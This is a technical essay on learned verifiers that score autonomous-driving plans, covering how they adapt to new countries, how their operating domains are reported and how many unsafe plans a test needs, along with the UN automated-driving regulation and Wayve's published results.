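None of these studies adapts a verifier. Their methods transfer only in part, because a planner can learn from good driving alone, while a verifier must also learn which plans are bad. Recordings from a new city contain few bad plans, but developers could create some by altering the recorded paths, then label them with a rule-based evaluator that uses the local map and traffic rules. NOMAD's simulator could supply more, since its cars can collide and leave the road while they learn. But its scenes have no camera images, so they would suit only a verifier that works from maps and vehicle positions.

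Adaptation without labels is riskier for a verifier. Suppose it gives a plan to drive on the wrong side of the road a 70% probability of being safe. Training that only reduces uncertainty can push this towards 100%, because it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. A verifier could compare its predictions with what happens after the car carries out a plan, but there would be no such outcomes for the plans it rejected. The comparison could therefore reveal some false acceptances, in the worst case through an accident, but hardly any false rejections.

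The remedy also depends on what has changed. Developers can vary the training images to handle new cameras, as GTRS does. They can train on the local rules to handle new laws, as DriveOPD does. In a system like DriveReferee, which computes its verdicts from a map, they may only need to adapt the perception network. RoCA's variance could help developers choose which unfamiliar scenes to label, but they would still need to add scenes that look familiar yet fall under different rules.

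After any such change, a gate needs a new threshold, based on drives not used in the adaptation. *SAFECAST* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots, changing the data used to train and calibrate a failure detector for shifted conditions while keeping the robot's policy fixed. Developers would also need to retest the verifier in its original cities, because it could perform worse there after adaptation, as the multi-expert planner did.

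### A new planner with an old verifier

Updating only the planner can leave the old verifier choosing the worst of the new plans. In the earlier example, a verifier trained in right-hand traffic scores plans on the wrong side of a Singapore street 2 points higher on average than plans on the correct side. If the planner has adapted so well that 15 of its 16 candidates keep left, a random choice would put the car on the wrong side about 6% of the time. The old verifier would pick the one wrong-side plan in about 59% of scenes, assuming the quality of plans on each side still varies with a standard deviation of 1 point.

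An old verifier used as a gate may reject the new planner's correct plans and make the car brake repeatedly for no reason. If developers use the old verifier as a reward for further training, the planner can learn to drive on the wrong side of the road again.

Even in the home city, a conformal threshold calibrated on a planner's unsafe plans loses its guarantee when the planner is updated, because the new planner's unsafe plans may contain different errors. With test-time adaptation, the planner can change at every frame, so no fixed calibration set matches it exactly.

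Updating the planner does not necessarily do harm. Sample-and-Verify worked almost as well with two planners it had not trained on, though that test used the same streets. Before releasing a new planner, developers can run the old verifier on the new planner's candidates in labelled scenes from both the old and the new city, and keep the old planner in use until the old verifier and new planner pass together.

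## How to report where a verifier works

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. The definition in the SAE J3016 standard, quoted in a French government paper on describing such domains (DGITM, 2022), covers environmental, geographic and time limits and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

Developers usually state an ODD for the whole car, but a verifier needs its own. A car might be allowed to drive at night even though its verifier learned only from daytime recordings. No evidence would support the verifier's night-time scores, even if the planner and brakes worked perfectly.

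### What the report should contain

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Job | Choosing, gating or rewarding, with any threshold or margin |
| Training data | Hours from each place, recording dates, weather and light |
| Sensors and vehicle | Number, position, angle and optics of the sensors, and the vehicle's dimensions |
| Labels | Who or what gave the verdicts, and which rules they ignore |
| Status of each condition | Tested, inferred or never tested |
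| Results | False acceptances and false rejections for each condition and for important combinations, as counts |
| Overlap with the planner | Shared recordings, sensors and image networks |

The dates of the recordings matter because roads and laws change. A verifier trained on data from before a city introduced bus lanes may approve plans that are now illegal there.

A condition counts as tested only if the verifier scored labelled plans in it. Developers who infer how the verifier performs in other conditions should state their evidence, as in "light fog, inferred from results in rain". They should also list the conditions they never tested, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a missing condition was untested or tested successfully.

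Ratios between conditions need absolute values beside them, since ratios alone were misleading for the planners moved between Boston and Singapore.

Chen and colleagues already report several of these fields for DriveReward-1B, their VLM-based verifier. They name the training set, the source of each label and the limitation of a single front camera. They also state that they froze the verifier's image network, which comes from the InternVL3 family. Two of the planners they trained with the verifier's rewards belong to the same family, so a full report would include whether planner and verifier use the same image network, since they might then overlook the same hazards.

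Their accuracy figures cover five of the seven scores. They left out comfort because nearly every plan gets full marks for it, and time to collision because they consider the collision score an adequate substitute. The 80.6% accuracy on collisions also barely constrains the false-acceptance rate. It means about 970 wrong verdicts on 5,000 plans. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of those plans ended in a collision. The verifier could have approved anywhere from none of these 1,000 plans, if every error was a false rejection, to 97% of them, if every error was a false acceptance.

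### How many unsafe plans a test needs

Let f be the true share of unsafe plans that a gate accepts. If developers test it on n independent unsafe plans, the probability that it accepts none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest value of f that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a gate accepts none of 300 unsafe plans, the limit f is 0.99%, so the gate may still accept about one unsafe plan in a hundred. With 30 plans the limit is 9.5%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the gate accepts one of the 300, the limit rises to 1.6%.

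Only unsafe plans count towards n. If a planner errs in 2% of scenes, a test set of 10,000 scenes contains 200 unsafe plans, which is too few to establish a 1% limit. Developers can add artificial errors, but they should count them separately from the planner's own in the report.

A report should also convert the rate per unsafe plan into distance driven. If the planner proposes an unsafe plan every 500 kilometres and the gate accepts 1% of them, it will accept one every 50,000 kilometres on average.

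Frames from one drive are not independent. A car that approaches a stopped lorry for three seconds, with ten frames a second, yields 30 images of the same lorry in the same light. A verifier that recognises the lorry in one of them will probably recognise it in most of the others. A rough correction for this is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's errors within a drive. For 300 frames from ten drives with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 19. If the gate accepts no unsafe plan in these frames, the limit is about 14% instead of 1%.

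When ρ is unknown, developers can count drives instead. Singapore's part of the NAVSIM test data comes from only 13 recordings. Even if every recording contained an unsafe plan and a gate made no false acceptances, the share of Singapore drives with a false acceptance could be as high as 21%. Drives may also share a district, a season or a badly fitted camera, in which case 13 overstates the number of independent drives.

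An average over countries can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose a gate accepts 1% of 1,000 unsafe plans in each of four countries and 30% of 100 unsafe plans in a fifth. Pooling all the plans gives an acceptance rate of 1.7%, which looks harmless. Weighting the countries equally gives 6.8%, which looks suspicious, but only separate results for each country show the 30% rate.

Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. The five factors that Mallak and Maalouf used for driving environments have 96 possible combinations, so a full test with 300 independent unsafe plans for each would need 28,800 plans. Developers could instead test one familiar condition and every condition that differs from it in one or two factors. Eight conditions differ in one factor and 24 differ in two, so this test would need 9,900 plans. Developers could reduce this further by testing only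 the pairs of changes that are common on local roads or likely to affect the same sensor, such as rain at night for a camera.

With 33 limits, each at 95% confidence, one or two may be too low by chance. Mallak and Maalouf compare driving models using Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Developers could apply the same correction in a verifier report, or at least state how many conditions they tested.

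### Separating the causes of a failure

If a verifier does badly in a new city, its developers need to know whether the images, the rules or the candidate trajectories caused the failure. Mallak and Maalouf's test design, which changes a set number of factors at a time, provides a starting point. Their models steer a car directly, so there are no candidates to hold fixed. For a verifier, the procedure could be as follows:

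1. Choose scenes the verifier has not trained on, and save a fixed set of candidate trajectories for each, including many unsafe ones.
2. Run the verifier on these candidates under familiar conditions.
3. Change one factor, such as the weather in the images or the height of the camera, and run it again on the same candidates.
4. Check whether the change alters any correct verdict. Raindrops on a lens do not, but ice on the road does.
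5. Compare the two verdicts on each plan.
6. Repeat the test with pairs of factors.

Comparing verdicts plan by plan makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a gate accepts 20 of 1,000 independent unsafe plans in dry images and 35 of the same plans in rainy ones. If five plans pass only in the dry images and 20 only in the rainy ones, the other 975 verdicts are unchanged and provide no evidence about whether rain has an effect. If rain made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The same totals from two separate sets of 1,000 plans would be much weaker evidence, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

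Testing two factors together shows whether they reinforce each other. If rain raises the false acceptance rate from 1% to 3% and darkness raises it from 1% to 4%, adding the two increases to the baseline gives an expected 6% for a rainy night. A measured rate of 15% would mean the combination adds another 9 points, which testing each factor alone could not reveal.

The correct verdict can come from a rule-based evaluator or from local raters, and using both helps to locate the fault.

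| Verifier and evaluator | Evaluator and local raters | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Agree | The verifier misreads the scene or misjudges the plan |
| Agree | Disagree | The rules behind the labels do not suit the place |
| Disagree | Disagree | Both problems are possible, so compare the verifier with the raters directly |

Developers can investigate a misreading further by giving the verifier a correct map, as Yu and colleagues did with DriveReferee. Raters can also disagree with each other, so several should judge each plan.

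A change of country is harder to break down because it alters many factors at once. Mirroring the images and candidates of a Boston scene would isolate the effect of left-hand traffic while keeping the streets otherwise similar. Mirroring also reverses the writing on signs, so this works best in scenes without readable signs.

Finally, developers should let the planner propose new candidates under the changed conditions. If the verifier handled the fixed candidates well but fails on the new ones, the planner's proposals are the likely cause. Developers still need to run a closed-loop test.

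### A sample report

Suppose a developer has trained a gate on NAVSIM and tested it on new recordings from the same four cities. In this example, † marks invented details, and the rest describes NAVSIM and its scoring rules.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Gate with a fixed threshold† |
| Training places | Las Vegas 72% of the hours, Boston 12%, Pittsburgh 10%, Singapore 6% |
| Recording dates | March to October 2021† |
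| Weather and light | No night driving or heavy rain |
| Sensors and vehicle | Three forward-facing cameras† on one type of car† |
| Labels | PDMS, which ignores traffic lights, stop signs and driving direction |
| Overlap with the planner | Same training scenes and same frozen image network† |
| Tested | Dry days in four cities, and redrawn images of heavy rain by day and night† |
| Inferred | Light fog, from the redrawn rain† |
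| Never tested | Snow, slippery roads, other countries, other vehicles and closed-loop driving† |

The developer took one unsafe plan from each drive. Both local raters and the rule-based evaluator checked the plans, so "unsafe" here includes driving on the wrong side. The figures in the next table are invented†, except the upper limits, which are calculated from the counts at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Unsafe plans† | False acceptances† | Rate | Upper limit | Safe plans rejected† |
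|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, dry day | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Boston, dry day | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Pittsburgh, dry day | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% | 6% |
| Singapore, dry day | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 12% |
| Las Vegas, redrawn as heavy rain | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, redrawn as heavy rain at night | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 18% |

If the developer had decided before testing that the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate could be at most 3%, the gate would pass only in Las Vegas and Boston on dry days. Pittsburgh fails despite having no false acceptances, because 80 plans are too few to bring its upper limit down to 3%. Pittsburgh needs more testing, whereas Singapore needs a better verifier. Pooling the four cities gives a false-acceptance rate of 1.4%, which would hide the problem in Singapore.

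In four† of the six accepted Singapore plans, the car drives on the wrong side of an empty road. The rule-based evaluator also gave these plans full marks, so the error is in the labels and more training on PDMS would not help.

For the rain test, the developer redrew the images from 300 of the Las Vegas drives. The gate accepted three† of the 300 plans with the original images and nine with the redrawn ones. This increase measures only the effect of appearance, so the results do not support using the gate on real wet roads.

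### Standards for models and operating conditions

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are an obvious template. These short documents accompany trained models and describe their intended use, their training and test data, and their results for separate groups and combinations of groups. A model card for a verifier could use cities and weather as its groups. The format applies to any model, so it does not require reporting a false-acceptance rate or the data a verifier shares with its planner.

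ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for the conditions, sorting them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). If two developers use these categories, readers can more easily compare their lists of tested conditions. The standard describes where a system should work but sets no accuracy requirement for a verifier.

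ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any broken part. A verifier creates such a hazard if it approves a collision because fog hides a lorry, even though the software and camera are working as designed. Developers who follow the standard search for conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk from conditions they have not yet discovered. A verifier report's list of untested conditions could guide that search.

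UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard covers operating conditions and machine learning in general. A safety case for a gate might include the claim that the gate accepts no more than 1% of the planner's unsafe plans in dry daytime traffic in Boston, with the counts and sampling method as evidence. None of these standards was designed specifically for models that score trajectories.

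Other work addresses whether the tests cover the ODD. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) is the British edition of ISO 34505, which sets out how to evaluate test scenarios and turn them into test cases. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) explores ways to measure whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of an ODD. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, describes a machine-readable ODD format that would help developers measure how often each condition occurs and how well a vehicle performs in it. A verifier's results could use the same format.

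### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The rules come in two forms. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that UN Regulation No. 185 provides for official approval of vehicle types, and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation leaves each country to put the requirements into its own law. The United States belongs to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency, a country that finds it can't adopt such rules has to explain why in writing.

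Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then take effect immediately, except in countries that have objected or opted out. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

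The rules apply to systems that do the whole driving task, and AUTOCRYPT says they require such a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its ODD. According to the Regulation text quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must explain how they chose their test scenarios, and which metrics and targets they used to decide that the tests cover the ODD and its boundaries. Assessors then consider simulation, test tracks and public roads together.

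Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage and describes it as a pass-or-fail criterion. However, the forum's own session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), says the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, likewise says the draft sets no single performance threshold. Manufacturers therefore have to propose and defend their own coverage targets.

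The summaries by NHTSA, Foretellix and AUTOCRYPT mention no separate requirement for learned verifiers. AUTOCRYPT quotes a definition of the driving system as all the hardware and software that together perform the driving task, which would include a verifier that runs in the car. A verifier used only to train the planner seems to fall outside this definition, though its errors could still affect how the car drives.

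A test of the whole car may reveal little about its verifier. If the planner proposes only five unsafe plans during the test and the verifier rejects them all, the verifier's false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 45%. The car may be safe enough in those conditions because the planner rarely errs. In a new country where the planner errs more often, the car's safety would depend much more on the verifier. Mutual recognition lets a manufacturer test a car in one country and sell it in another, which makes separate results for each country more useful.

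GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* will give more detailed guidance on subjects including ODDs, safety cases and the credibility of simulations. The forum plans to discuss it in November 2026, with a vote expected in March, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. A separate draft resolution on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which the forum discussed in 2023, is more relevant to updating a planner. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, software updates to AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Developers would have to consider a new planner and its old verifier together.

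### Wayve's results in new countries

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, published results from its move to American roads in March 2025. The results are for a complete driving model, not a verifier alone. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that the company collected 500 hours of US driving data over eight weeks. After training on these data, the model approached its British performance in cities and on motorways. The article does not name a performance measure, so its figures are hard to interpret.

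| Result in James's article | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|
| Near-British performance after 500 hours of American data | The measure, the values in both countries, and the test routes and weather |
| A threefold "performance boost" in Germany over the first American tests | Both values, and whether the models and routes were comparable |
| An eightfold improvement on a new vehicle after 100 hours of data from it | The starting value, and how the sensors and vehicle size changed |
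| Better results from British, American and German data than from local data alone | The amount of data used in each case |

If the measure were the distance between interventions by a safety driver, a threefold improvement could mean going from 10 to 30 kilometres or from 1,000 to 3,000. The German figure also compares results in Germany with earlier ones from the United States, so it does not measure what the model gained from training in Germany. German roads may have been easier, or the model may have improved in the meantime.

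The American result shows adaptation with 500 hours of local data, about five times the size of NAVSIM's training set. The model was "approaching" British performance according to James, but reached parity according to a caption credited to Wayve in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*.

Wayve's later road trips come closer to a test of zero-shot transfer. Wayve (2025) says that a single model drove in 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia, with "no retraining". This coverage is broad, but a short visit provides little evidence of how well the model drives in a particular city. If, hypothetically, the model drove once in each city without a failure, its overall failure rate per drive would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, assuming independent drives. For a single city, one faultless drive would rule out only failure rates above 95% with the same confidence.

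The definition of "zero-shot" also matters. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, uses the term for Wayve's driving in more than 500 cities without fine-tuning for each city beforehand. That definition allows the training data to include recordings from the same city. Wayve's slides about the road trips separate cities that are absent from the training data, such as Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan, from cities with limited data from partners, such as Seattle and Vancouver. Publishing the number of drives and failures for each group would show how much a little local data helps.
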